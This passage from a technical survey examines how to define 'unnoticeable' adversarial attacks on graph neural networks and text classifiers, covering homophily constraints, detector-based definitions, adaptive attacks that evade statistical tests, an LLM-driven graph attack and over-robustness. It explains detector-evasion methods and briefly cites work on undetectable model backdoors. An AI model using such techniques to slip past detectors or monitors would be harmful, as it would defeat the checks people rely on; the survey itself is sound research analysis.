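For example, suppose a paper has the features (1, 0) and two neighbours with the same features, and each neighbour has two links. The paper's homophily is 1. If an attacker links a new node with the features (0, 1) only to this paper, the paper's homophily falls to 0.82. If the new node has the features (−1, 1) instead, it falls to 0.38.

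The proposal was a response to graph injection attacks, in which the attacker leaves existing nodes and edges alone and adds fake nodes, much as a spammer opens new accounts. Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified neural network without defences, such an attack can do at least as much harm as editing the graph. Instead of adding a false edge between u and v, the attacker can add a new node linked to both and choose its features so that it has the same effect on u. The attacker can then adjust those features further to do more damage.

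These adjustments make the new node less and less similar to its target, so a defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes can undo most of the attack. Chen, Yang and colleagues concluded that attacks without a homophily constraint had exploited a shortcut and made such defences seem more robust than they were.

They did not enforce the limit Δ_H directly, because discarding every edge that broke it would have discarded all the injected edges. Instead, they added a reward to the attacker's objective, which became

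minimise (attack loss) − λ · (average homophily of the injected nodes)

where λ sets the weight of the reward. They tested this objective with five injection attacks, six datasets and 38 defence models. The table gives results for Cora. Each figure is the accuracy of the best model in a group of defences, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Homophily defences, without reward | Homophily defences, with reward | Strongest defences, without reward | Strongest defences, with reward |
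|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | not applicable | 87.3% | not applicable |
| PGD, nodes placed at random | 83.1% | 52.6% | 85.7% | 78.0% |
| MetaGIA | 83.6% | 49.3% | 85.9% | 76.8% |
| AGIA | 83.4% | 47.2% | 85.8% | 75.3% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 57.0% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| ATDGIA | 83.1% | 42.2% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

A simple network that ignores the edges scored 61.8%, so against these attacks a homophily defence was worse than not using the citations at all. However, the reward weakens attacks on networks without defences.

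Homophily has a clearer link to an observer than the degree distribution does, because some defence programs check it. Chen, Yang and colleagues call these programs "external examiners" and treat getting past them as approximate evidence that an attack is homophily unnoticeable. They suggest that database administrators could also spot the fake nodes, but they tested only programs. The reward pushes the injected nodes towards the highest possible similarity, whereas the definition requires the whole homophily distribution to stay close to the original. Jo and colleagues later found that attackers could largely evade the degree, clustering and homophily tests with little loss of effect.

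Homophily is linked only indirectly to the correct label. Chen, Yang and colleagues describe an unrealistic attack in which medical papers suddenly cite many linguistics papers. An editor might well find such citations odd, but the papers would still be about medicine. Conversely, if an attacker replaces a medical paper's text with text about linguistics and its citations with linguistics papers, its homophily can stay high while its correct topic changes.

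### A homophily bound for graphs with text

A more recent attack comes close to this second case. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, present BadGraph, an attack on graphs in which each node carries a text, such as the title of a paper. For each target paper, a language model makes three changes:

1. It removes the citation link to the most closely related neighbour.
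2. It adds a link to the least related of five candidate papers, which a graph network has selected for being very different from the target.
3. It picks a keyword that reflects the category of this unrelated paper, and rewrites the target's title to include the keyword and fit that category.

Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that the attack is stealthy because it hardly changes the homophily H of the whole graph. They state the bound

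|H(G′) − H(G)| ≤ C₁Δ_E + C₂L_Φτ(b_S)

The first term depends on Δ_E, the share of edges changed. The second limits how far the rewritten titles can move in text embedding space, where b_S is the maximum number of text edits, τ(b_S) is the resulting drift, and L_Φ describes how sensitive the text encoder is. C₁ and C₂ are positive constants that depend on the graph and the similarity measure. Without their values, the bound doesn't give a number for how much homophily might change.

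On a network of 169,343 papers from the preprint server arXiv, the attack altered only 1,000 papers and 0.17% of the edges. Average node homophily rose slightly, from 0.4257 to 0.4317, but the accuracy of the language model DeepSeek-V3 on the target papers fell from 64.6% to 22.9%.

However, an average over a large graph can hide large local changes. If the average covers all the papers, a rise of 0.006 adds up to about 1,000 units of similarity, or one unit per altered paper, which is the full range from no similarity to perfect similarity. Some of the change will have occurred in neighbouring papers, but the figures are compatible with drastic changes around each target, which someone examining a single altered paper might notice.

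Preserving the correct label is a more serious problem. DeepSeek-V3 classified papers in Cora from their titles and citation links with 71.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 67.0% when only the links were changed, 25.6% when only the titles were changed, and 17.0% when both were. Most of the effect therefore came from the new titles, which were written by a language model instructed to "generate a new paper" whose title matches a different category. A person who saw only the new title might well choose that category too. Chen, Wang and colleagues still count that answer as an error because they score it against the original label.

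## Can a detector serve as the definition?

Tests on degrees, clustering or homophily each fix in advance which property an observer will check. A more general definition leaves that choice to the observer and counts a perturbation as unnoticeable if no detector in a specified class can tell altered data from clean data.

### The gap between two rates

Let P be the distribution of clean inputs, Q the distribution of inputs that an attack produces, and D a detector that outputs 1 when it flags an input. The attack is undetectable to a class of detectors, up to a tolerance δ, if every D in the class satisfies

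Pr[D(x′) = 1] − Pr[D(x) = 1] ≤ δ, for random x′ from Q and x from P

The definition needs both rates, because a detector that flags everything catches every altered input. For any detector at all, the gap is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all possible inputs x

Suppose a detector only counts the rare words in an email. Among clean emails, 70% contain none, 20% contain one and 10% contain more. Among altered emails, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The total variation distance (TV) is ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3. A detector that flags every email with a rare word reaches this limit, since it catches 60% of the altered emails and flags 30% of the clean ones. Le Cam's lemma, which *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies to AI-generated content, gives the same limit in terms of errors. The share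 of altered inputs missed and the share of clean inputs flagged must add up to at least 1 − TV, or 0.7 here.

Many detectors give a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often summarise such a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a random altered input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that for any two distributions

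AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For the emails this gives at most 0.755. The number of rare words, used directly as the score, reaches 0.665.

One successful detector proves that the two distributions differ, but the failure of several detectors doesn't prove that they are the same. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers suspected altered texts 38.9 percentage points more often than originals. The distance between those two collections is therefore at least 0.389, and a better detector might find a larger gap.

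The definition also applies to an attack method as a whole, not to a single altered sentence. It doesn't list the permitted inputs, so researchers can't use it directly as the perturbation set for a robustness certificate.

### The observer's data and computing power

An observer who sees many inputs from the same source can detect a difference too small to show in one. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) explains why. If the distance is δ, there is some group of texts that the altered source produces more often than the clean source, by exactly δ. The observer collects n independent texts and counts how many fall in this group. With a cut-off halfway between the two expected counts, the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates is at least

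1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2)

For δ = 0.1 and 1,000 texts, this is about 0.99, so an attacker who sends one altered email is much less likely to be detected than one who sends a thousand. Mixing altered texts with clean ones also helps the attacker. If only 5% of the texts in each batch are altered, δ falls to 0.005, and the observer needs 400 times as many texts for the same guarantee.

This calculation assumes that the observer knows which texts to count. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that such results treat human and AI writing as two single, known distributions. A developer can learn what AI text looks like by querying the models, but human writing comes from many different people. Someone looking for tampering knows even less, because the attacker may use an unfamiliar method.

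Computing power matters as well. Cryptographers call P and Q computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm A satisfies

|Pr[A(z) = 1 for z from P] − Pr[A(z) = 1 for z from Q]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is a security parameter, such as the length of a key, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ. As *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes, 1/2ⁿ shrinks this fast and 1/n¹⁰ does not. Two distributions can meet this condition even when their total variation distance is close to 1. For example, a secure generator expands a short random key into a long sequence that looks random. An observer with unlimited time could recognise the sequence by trying every key, but no practical program could.

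*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which studies models with a hidden trigger, defines undetectability separately for observers who can only query the model and for observers who can only compute certain statistics. A claim that altered text or graphs are undetectable also needs to name the class of detectors it covers, because the term is too vague otherwise.

### Nodes that pass one test and fail another

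Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, showed how much the choice of observer matters for graphs. They tested fake nodes from an injection attack called G-NIA with five standard anomaly detectors, which look for data points unlike the rest. On average, the detectors found 98% of the fake nodes. When the attack also used the homophily reward of Chen, Yang and colleagues, they still found 91%. Removing the flagged nodes cut G-NIA's success in causing misclassifications from about 99% to 20%. (The detection figures cover only fake nodes, so they don't by themselves give the gap in the formal definition.)

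Tao and colleagues therefore proposed a definition based on distributions. It requires that fake nodes and their surroundings, including both links and features, follow the same distribution as normal nodes and theirs. To approximate this, they train the attack against a discriminator, a second program that classifies nodes as fake or normal, instead of using a fixed rule. Attacks trained this way evaded the anomaly detectors much better.

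The narrower standard is still in use. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu et al., 2025) calls its attack unnoticeable because the injected nodes resemble the original ones and so tend to preserve homophily. But the detection rate under the earlier homophily reward was 91%, so preserving homophily isn't enough to show that other detectors would miss the nodes.

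A language model can also serve as the observer. *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2024) fine-tuned one to judge edges, and its defence removed an average of 82.4% of malicious edges across five datasets. On a network of arXiv papers, a model fine-tuned on papers from the same source identified malicious edges best, so detection also depended on the observer's training data.

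### Statistical tests under an adaptive attack

Jo and colleagues tested four established measures of noticeability: a likelihood-ratio test on degrees, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on degrees, clustering and homophily. They argued that using these measures assumes a naive defender who checks one simple statistic. An attacker who knows the statistic can work around it, so the researchers built an adaptive attack, which is tailored to the specific test in use.

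The attack uses PGD, a method guided by the model's gradients, to propose four times as many false edges as the budget allows. It then adds these edges one at a time, choosing the edge that keeps the noticeability score lowest, until it has used up the budget. On Cora, with budgets from 4% to 20% of the edges, this lowered the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four measures. The attack lost at most 2 percentage points of its effect on the classifier's accuracy, and against the clustering and likelihood-ratio tests it became more effective.

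The scores also stayed near zero until the attacker had altered about 5% to 12% of the edges. None of the tests found a significant difference below 10%, which is about 528 edges on this version of Cora.

From these results, Jo and colleagues derived two requirements for a good measure. An attacker who tries to lower the score should either fail or lose much of the attack's effect, a property they call non-bypassability. The measure should also be sensitive, so that the score rises clearly even when an adaptive attack changes only a few edges.

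These requirements are reasonable but not sufficient. A program that stores the original graph and outputs 1 whenever any edge differs would meet both, because it responds to the smallest change and no attacker can lower its score without giving up the attack. But it would also output 1 after an ordinary change, such as a new paper citing an old one. A useful measure must tolerate normal changes, and a defender must be able to apply it.

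### A learned score for each edge

Jo and colleagues' own measure, HideNSeek, relies on an edge scorer called LEO. The scorer estimates how likely each edge is to have been in the original graph, but it trains only on the attacked graph:

1. It treats all existing edges as examples of genuine edges, and an equal number of random unlinked pairs as examples of false ones.
2. Three modules score each pair. One is an ordinary graph neural network, one infers a new set of links and applies a network to those, and one measures how similar the two nodes are. LEO combines their scores with learned weights.
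3. In every training round, it drops the lowest-scoring edges from the genuine examples, because the attacker may have added them.

The original graph comes in only afterwards, when the researchers mark which edges were false. HideNSeek is then the AUROC of the scorer, which here is the chance that a random original edge scores higher than a random false one. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. If three original edges score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false edges score 0.5 and 0.2, the original edge wins in five of the six pairs, giving 0.83. The value doesn't shrink merely because the attacker added few edges, which is why Jo and colleagues chose it. (The formulas for the two rates in the paper's appendix are not the standard ones and would not produce an AUROC, but its description of the labels fits the usual calculation.)

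They compared LEO with eleven other edge scorers on six graphs, under five attacks that changed 10% of the edges. LEO was best in 23 of the 28 combinations of graph and attack they could run. The table shows the AUROC on Cora for LEO and four simpler scorers. The DICE attack links nodes of different classes and cuts links within classes, while Metattack chooses edges by estimating how they will affect training.

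| Attack | LEO | Feature similarity | Degrees | Clustering | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random new edges | 0.894 | 0.802 | 0.672 | 0.583 | 0.639 |
| DICE | 0.899 | 0.809 | 0.663 | 0.587 | 0.645 |
| PGD | 0.874 | 0.809 | 0.738 | 0.630 | 0.731 |
| Structack | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.880 | 0.590 | 0.730 |
| Metattack | 0.894 | 0.840 | 0.549 | 0.644 | 0.682 |

Comparing the features of two linked papers already works fairly well on Cora. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages with low homophily, the same comparison scored 0.45 to 0.52, about the same as guessing, while LEO scored 0.93 to 0.98.

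Simple scorers nevertheless beat LEO in some cases. Against PGD, a scorer based on node degrees reached 0.943 on Chameleon, another Wikipedia network, where LEO reached 0.880. Homophily also beat LEO on the social network LastFMAsia, and clustering beat it on Squirrel. An attack that LEO misses might therefore still be detectable from the degrees, which is a good reason to define undetectability by a class of detectors instead of a single one.

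Jo and colleagues built a similar scorer for node features and compared it with Nettack's test of which words occur together. On altered features in Cora, the learned scorer had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.94 for one attack, compared with 0.52 to 0.63 for the word test. For Metattack, the learned scorer had an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with 0.715 to 0.765 for the word test.

False edges, like altered texts, can be so rare that most of the edges a detector flags are genuine. If an attacker adds 106 edges to the Cora graph, an increase of 2%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 might flag 83 of them along with about 792 original edges, or 15% of the originals. Removing the flagged edges can still help the classifier. In Jo and colleagues' tests, filtering with LEO gave up to 12.4% better accuracy than the best competing filter.

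### Can an attacker evade a learned detector?

HideNSeek can be evaded, but less easily than the four older measures. Jo and colleagues' adaptive attack lowered its score by less than it lowered the others. In a wider test on all six graphs, they calculated how much an attacker could lower each score on average for the same damage to the classifier. On LastFMAsia, the reduction for HideNSeek was 85% smaller than for the next-best measure. However, the attacker in this test could choose only the order in which to add a fixed set of edges. An attacker free to search for new edges might do better.

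The percentages also make HideNSeek look better than it is because of its scale. The older scores can fall to zero, whereas an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. An attack that lowered HideNSeek from 0.9 to 0.5 would be completely undetectable by the scorer, but the reduction would be only 44%.

A more general result gives reason to doubt that any detector will be impossible to evade. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε could be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. The classifier takes an altered input and searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts. If the detector accepts the clean original, the search always succeeds, because the original is within that distance. Any input it finds is at most ε from the original, where a robust detector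 accepts only inputs that the model labels correctly. The classifier can therefore return the model's label for the input it found.

The search may take far too long to be practical, but researchers can use the proof to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. The argument works for any proper distance, including the number of edits to a text or graph. A perfect detector of small changes would thus nearly solve robust classification, which makes it a demanding requirement for a definition of the attack.

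Recent detectors of altered text have a more specific weakness. *RTD-Guard* (2026) uses a model trained to spot words that another model has swapped in. It relies on the observation that attacks often push a text only just past the classifier's decision boundary, so disturbing the swapped words easily changes the prediction. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) masks the most important words in turn and measures how far the text's embedding moves. Neither method needs the original text. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses what a masked language model has learned about normal text.

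Two of these methods look for fragile predictions, and fragility is partly a property of the attacked model. A sentence could read naturally and still be detectable because the classifier's prediction for it is unstable. If researchers used such a detector as a constraint, the set of allowed perturbations would depend on the attacked model, whereas under the constraints of Morris and colleagues it is the same for every model. An attacker could also keep changing words until the prediction became stable, though this would alter the text more heavily.

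Experience with AI-written text suggests that attackers find ways around particular detectors. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, one round of paraphrasing reduced the AUROC of the detector DetectGPT from 96.5% to 59.8%.

### Who has the original graph?

Zheng and colleagues object to tests that compare a graph with its original. In a poisoning attack, a defender who had the original graph could train on it. A defender without it has nothing to compare the attacked graph with, so it makes no sense to require that the attack preserve the original's degree distribution. People can tell that a photograph looks strange without seeing the original, but these tests need the original graph. Zheng and colleagues add that even a defender who noticed a shift in the degrees would not know which edges to remove.

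Chen and colleagues, who proposed the homophily constraint, agree that poisoning is the harder case. Without the original, a defender can't tell how heavily the attacker has altered the data or whether the labels still fit. Good training results don't rule out these problems. When Chen and colleagues gave Cora random labels, a graph network still learned to reproduce nearly all of them.

The defender is in a better position against an evasion attack, because the training graph is clean. The defender can compare new nodes, such as papers or user accounts, with that graph even without a clean version of those nodes. Both groups therefore recommend studying evasion, with test nodes that the model has not seen during training.

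The objection rules out tests that need an exact copy of the original, at least as models of what a defender would notice in a poisoned graph, but it doesn't rule out a definition based on detectors. A detector needs information about what clean data generally look like, not the clean version of the item it is checking. For example, the operator of a spam filter can recognise a suspicious email without the draft it came from. HideNSeek applies the same idea to poisoning by training its scorer on the attacked graph alone. Only the researchers need the original, to check the scorer's results.

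A defender might also have an older clean copy of the graph. Last year's citation network contains none of this year's papers, so training on it wouldn't solve the problem, but it would show which kinds of citation are normal. The detector would then have to distinguish an attack from a year of ordinary growth.

A company may have millions of clean emails but usually only one citation network, so it still can't easily estimate a distribution over whole graphs. Tao et al. and Jo et al. instead work with many nodes or edges from one graph. These are not independent, because neighbouring nodes share links, so the formula for n independent texts doesn't apply. In a poisoned graph, the scorer also learns partly from the attacker's edges. LEO drops the most suspicious edges, but a large or well-disguised attack could distort its model of a normal edge.

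Zheng and colleagues recommend judging unnoticeability from the defender's point of view and revising the definition as defences improve. If someone publishes a better detector, attackers can add evading it to their constraints, though hiding from one defence may make an attack weaker against others. This approach is realistic, but an attack that counts as unnoticeable one year may not count as unnoticeable the next.

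### Perfectly hidden and still misleading

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, worked out what an attacker gives up by becoming undetectable. They studied agents that act on a series of observations, such as sensor readings, and required that

KL(clean observations ‖ attacked observations) ≤ ε

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how much more likely a clean observation is without the attack than with it. The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so an ε of 0.02 keeps any detector's gap to 0.1 or less. If ε is 0, the two distributions are identical, and even an ideal detector can only guess.

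In their simplest example, the world is in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent acts on the state it observes. Its expected reward is 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the reward to 0, but the agent then sees state 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3, which makes the attack detectable. A more careful attacker always lies in state 1 but lies only half the time in state 2. The agent then sees state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, exactly as it would without an attack. Yet two thirds of its observations are false, and its expected reward falls to 1/6.

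The same can happen with text. If a collection of film reviews is half positive and half negative, an attacker can swap each positive review with a negative one. The collection still contains the same reviews, so a detector that sees only the texts cannot find the attack, even though the correct label for every entry has changed.

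## When does a small change alter the correct label?

An undetectable change can still alter every label, so checking whether a change is detectable can't replace checking whether it alters the correct label. A more direct approach is to define an attack in terms of the correct label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) did this with images in mind, and *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to graphs.

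### Which answers count as errors?

Researchers have used several definitions of an adversarial error, often without saying which. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three. Here f is the model, c gives the true label, x is the original input and x′ is the altered one.

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x)
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′)

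If the model classified x correctly and the alteration keeps the true label, all three agree. They differ when the true label changes. For example, suppose a model correctly classifies "The film is not good" as negative, and an attacker deletes "not", which makes the correct label positive.

| Model's answer to "The film is good" | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
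| Positive | Error | Error | Correct |
| Negative | Correct | Correct | Error |

Only the error-region definition uses the label that fits the new sentence's own meaning. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) adopts it for this reason, and treats the other two as possible approximations when the true label of x′ is unknown. It usually is unknown, because datasets contain labels for original inputs but not altered ones. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* therefore uses the corrupted-instance definition instead.

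Suggala and colleagues handle the missing label with a reference classifier, a rule g that they treat as the source of correct answers. Their example for images is human vision. In the version by Gosch and colleagues, an attacker turns a graph G into G′ to mislead a model f about a node v. The altered graph is adversarial only if it meets three conditions:

1. f(G, v) = g(G, v). The model was right about the original.
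2. g(G′, v) = g(G, v). The change leaves the correct label as it was.
3. f(G′, v) ≠ g(G, v). The model changes its answer.

G′ must also lie in the perturbation set, so the attacker still has a budget. The definition does not address whether anyone would notice the change.

Condition 1 separates the model's ordinary mistakes from the effects of an attack. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) gives a definition for images that also requires the true label to stay the same, but it has no such condition. Under its definition, if the model already misclassifies an image, a perturbation that changes nothing counts as adversarial.

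The reference classifier also gives over-robustness an exact definition. A graph is an over-robust example if the model was right about the original, the reference changes its answer, and the model does not:

g(G′, v) ≠ g(G, v) but f(G′, v) = g(G, v)

A model that gives every node the same label has no adversarial examples, because its answer never changes. Conventional tests would rate it perfectly robust. Under the new definition, it is over-robust at every node it labels correctly if an attacker can change that node's correct label.

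### A graph with a calculable answer

To apply the definition, Gosch and colleagues needed graphs for which they could calculate g. They generated them with a contextual stochastic block model, a recipe for random graphs that adds one node at a time:

1. Toss a coin to decide the node's class.
2. Draw 21 features from a bell curve around the average for that class. The averages of the two classes are K standard deviations apart.
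3. Link the node to each earlier node with probability p = 0.63% if they share a class and q = 0.15% if they don't.

With 1,000 nodes, this gives each node about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, nearly the same as in Cora.

Because the recipe is known, so is the best possible classifier. Called the Bayes classifier, it picks whichever class is more probable given the features, the edges and the known labels of the other nodes. An edge to a member of class a is evidence for class a, since such edges are more common within a class. Compared with no edge, it shifts the logarithm of the odds by

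ln(p/q) + ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≈ 1.435 + 0.005 = 1.44

If the two classes are equally large, the log-odds that a node belongs to class a are therefore

F + 1.44 × (neighbours in a − neighbours in b)

where F is the evidence from the features.

Take a node with three neighbours in its own class and one in the other, and ignore the features for the moment. Its log-odds are 2 × 1.44 = 2.88, or about 18 to 1 in favour of its own class. An attacker who links it to one node of the other class reduces this to about 4 to 1. A second such edge produces a tie, and a third makes the other class about 4 times as likely. Deleting an edge within the class has the same effect as adding one across, and Gosch and colleagues prove that no other kind of edit changes the label faster. (If the classes differ in size, the missing edges also carry a little evidence. A difference of 20 nodes shifts the log-odds by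 only 0.1, but that is enough to break a tie.)

A node's features can increase the number of edges needed to change its correct label. Under the recipe, F averages K²/2 in favour of the correct class. This is 0.5 for K = 1, which offsets about a third of an edge, and 12.5 for K = 5, which offsets nearly nine edges. The table shows the share of nodes whose correct label changed when Gosch and colleagues linked them to nodes of the other class.

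| Edges added to the node | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| As many as it had | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than it had | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |
| *Accuracy of the Bayes classifier from features alone* | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |

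At K = 1, Nettack's usual budget of two more than the degree lets an attacker change the correct label of almost every node.

These figures count the nodes whose correct label an attacker can change, not the share of permitted graphs in which the label changes. A randomly chosen extra edge is about as likely to support the original class as to oppose it, so most random edits would change fewer labels. But attackers choose edges deliberately, and when Gosch and colleagues let Nettack use its whole budget at K = 1, the edges it picked changed the correct label of 90.1% of nodes.

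"Correct label" here means the most probable class given the evidence. The recipe fixes a node's class before it draws any edges, so a false edge added later can change which class is most probable but not the class itself. Similarly, forged citations don't alter what a paper is about, but enough of them would lead a sensible reader who trusted them to the wrong topic. If the task is to recover the paper's real topic, the model's answer is still wrong, even though no classifier with the same evidence could be expected to do better. The reference also treats every edge as genuine. A classifier that accounted for how often attackers forge links would give each edge less weight, so it would take more false edges to change its answer.

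### How much measured robustness is over-robustness?

A conventional test counts how many changes a prediction withstands. Gosch and colleagues divide this count by the node's degree and average it over all nodes to get R(f). They then repeat the calculation but stop counting once the correct label changes, which gives R(f, g). The over-robust share is

1 − R(f, g) / R(f)

Suppose a node has four neighbours, the attacker can add four edges, and the model's prediction stays the same after each addition. If the third edge changes the correct label, the prediction should have stayed the same only for the first two edges, so 50% of the model's robustness on this node is legitimate.

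The table gives the over-robust share at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to each node's degree. The "lookalike" attack links the target to nodes of the other class whose features most resemble its own. It is deliberately weak, because these new neighbours should have little effect on a network that relies on features. GR-BCD is a strong attack that uses the attacked model's gradients.

| Model | Accuracy | Lookalike attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
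|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores edges | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% | not applicable |
| Graph convolutional network | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| The same, with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% | not applicable |

Label propagation spreads known labels along a graph's edges. It starts with the training nodes' labels and, when combined with a network, the network's predictions for the other nodes. Each round combines the scores of a node's neighbours with the node's own starting scores to give its new scores. In these experiments, label propagation reduced over-robustness and raised accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%, close to the Bayes classifier's 90.3%.

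This suggests that the network was over-robust because it couldn't reliably identify neighbours from the other class. The Bayes classifier is given the neighbours' classes, but the network is given only their features, which are weakly related to class at K = 0.5. At K = 3, where features alone identify the class 92.6% of the time, the network's over-robust share under the lookalike attack was only 5.2%.

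The 30.3% figure applies to one combination of network, attack and budget, not to graph convolutional networks in general. A strong attack usually changes the prediction before the correct label changes, which leaves little over-robustness to measure. For the same reason, when Gosch and colleagues used the strongest attacks, Nettack and GR-BCD, they ranked the models in much the same order whether or not they accounted for changed labels. Models swapped places only if their scores were already close.

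Weak attacks gave misleading robustness rankings. Under DICE, which here added random edges between classes, label propagation looked like the least robust method by a wide margin, but its predictions had changed because the correct labels had changed. When Gosch and colleagues counted only perturbations made before the correct label changed, label propagation was the most robust method at K = 0.5 and below.

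They also checked whether preserving the degree distribution, as Nettack was designed to do, keeps the labels intact. They used a second kind of synthetic graph, whose degrees follow a power law. Applying Nettack's degree test barely changed the measured over-robustness.

### Do robustness and accuracy conflict?

Some earlier work concluded that a classifier must give up accuracy to become robust. Suggala and colleagues attribute this conclusion to the definition of robustness. Under the conventional definition, a robust classifier must give two nearby images the same label even when their correct labels differ, so any classifier is either wrong or "unrobust" on one of them.

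*Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) gives an example in which the true boundary between classes is where a point's first coordinate is 0.5. The conventional objective moves the classifier's boundary to 0.5 − ε, so the classifier mislabels unaltered points between 0.5 − ε and 0.5. The paper proposes a loss that does not penalize failures close to the true boundary, and calls these failures "reasonable gullibility".

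Gosch and colleagues prove a corresponding result for graphs. They consider a model that minimises

E + λ(λ₁A + λ₂O)

Here E is the chance that the model mislabels a new node, A is the chance that an attacker can find an adversarial graph for that node, and O is the chance of an over-robust one. The weights λ, λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each part. Whatever their values, any model that minimises the total is a Bayes classifier, so the demand for robustness costs no accuracy. The theorem has four assumptions:

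- The reference g is itself a Bayes classifier.
- The models under consideration include a Bayes classifier.
- Exact ties between classes have probability zero. The tie in the worked example would violate this, but continuous features make such ties practically impossible.
- The model classifies one new node, added to a graph whose other labels are all known.

The proof starts with a Bayes classifier, which gives the same labels as g. It therefore has no adversarial or over-robust examples, so A and O are both zero. Any classifier that differs from it on more than a negligible set of graphs has a larger E and, since A and O can't be negative, a larger total.

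Much of the result therefore follows from using the Bayes classifier to define the correct answer, since it can't be wrong by that standard. The theorem does refute the claim that such a model is impossible, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. The graph convolutional network at K = 0.5 was almost 19 percentage points less accurate than the Bayes classifier, and Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common graph networks can represent a Bayes classifier.

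They also prove that a model can be perfectly robust and still always wrong. An example is a two-class model that always gives the opposite of the Bayes classifier's answer. An attack can't make it wrong because it already is, so A = 0. Its answer changes whenever the correct label does, so O = 0.

Suggala and colleagues had proved the version for independent data points such as images. They also considered a reference that is not quite a Bayes classifier. Accuracy and robustness then conflict again, because the model has to move towards the Bayes classifier to become more accurate and towards the reference to become more robust. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, adds that a Bayes classifier has to be right only where data can occur, so it may have adversarial examples elsewhere. This doesn't matter for the synthetic graphs, since the recipe can produce any pattern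 of edges, but it can matter for images, because an altered photograph may be one that no camera would ever take.

The older definition also avoids conflict if no input lies within ε of another with a different correct label. Suggala and colleagues call this a margin condition. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) offers evidence that it holds for images. In four standard datasets, apart from a few very noisy examples, the distance between images of different classes was 3 to 7 times the usual attack budget. The closest two MNIST training digits from different classes differed by 0.737 in the L-infinity norm. A classifier could therefore give the same answer everywhere within about 0.37 of each training digit without contradicting any label.

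### Digits that people relabel and models don't

The distances between images in a dataset don't show how little a digit must change before people read it as a different digit, because the nearest such picture may not be in the dataset. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such pictures. When a model keeps the original label for one, they call it an invariance-based adversarial example. This is the same failure as over-robustness, with human judgement as the reference.

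Their program took an MNIST digit and searched the training set for the closest image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then moved the original towards that image within the budget. For the L-0 norm, it also grouped the differing pixels and tried to leave out groups that weren't needed to change the digit. One of the researchers made more examples by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

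Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

| Norm and size of change | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L-0, about 26 pixels in successful examples | 55% | not reported |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People read about a fifth of the program's digits as something else even at 0.3, which is within the distance that seemed safe based on the dataset alone.

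Tramèr and colleagues used these images to test a certified model, whose developers had proved that it gives at least 87% of MNIST test digits their original label under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the model returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but the original label is no longer correct for many of these images.

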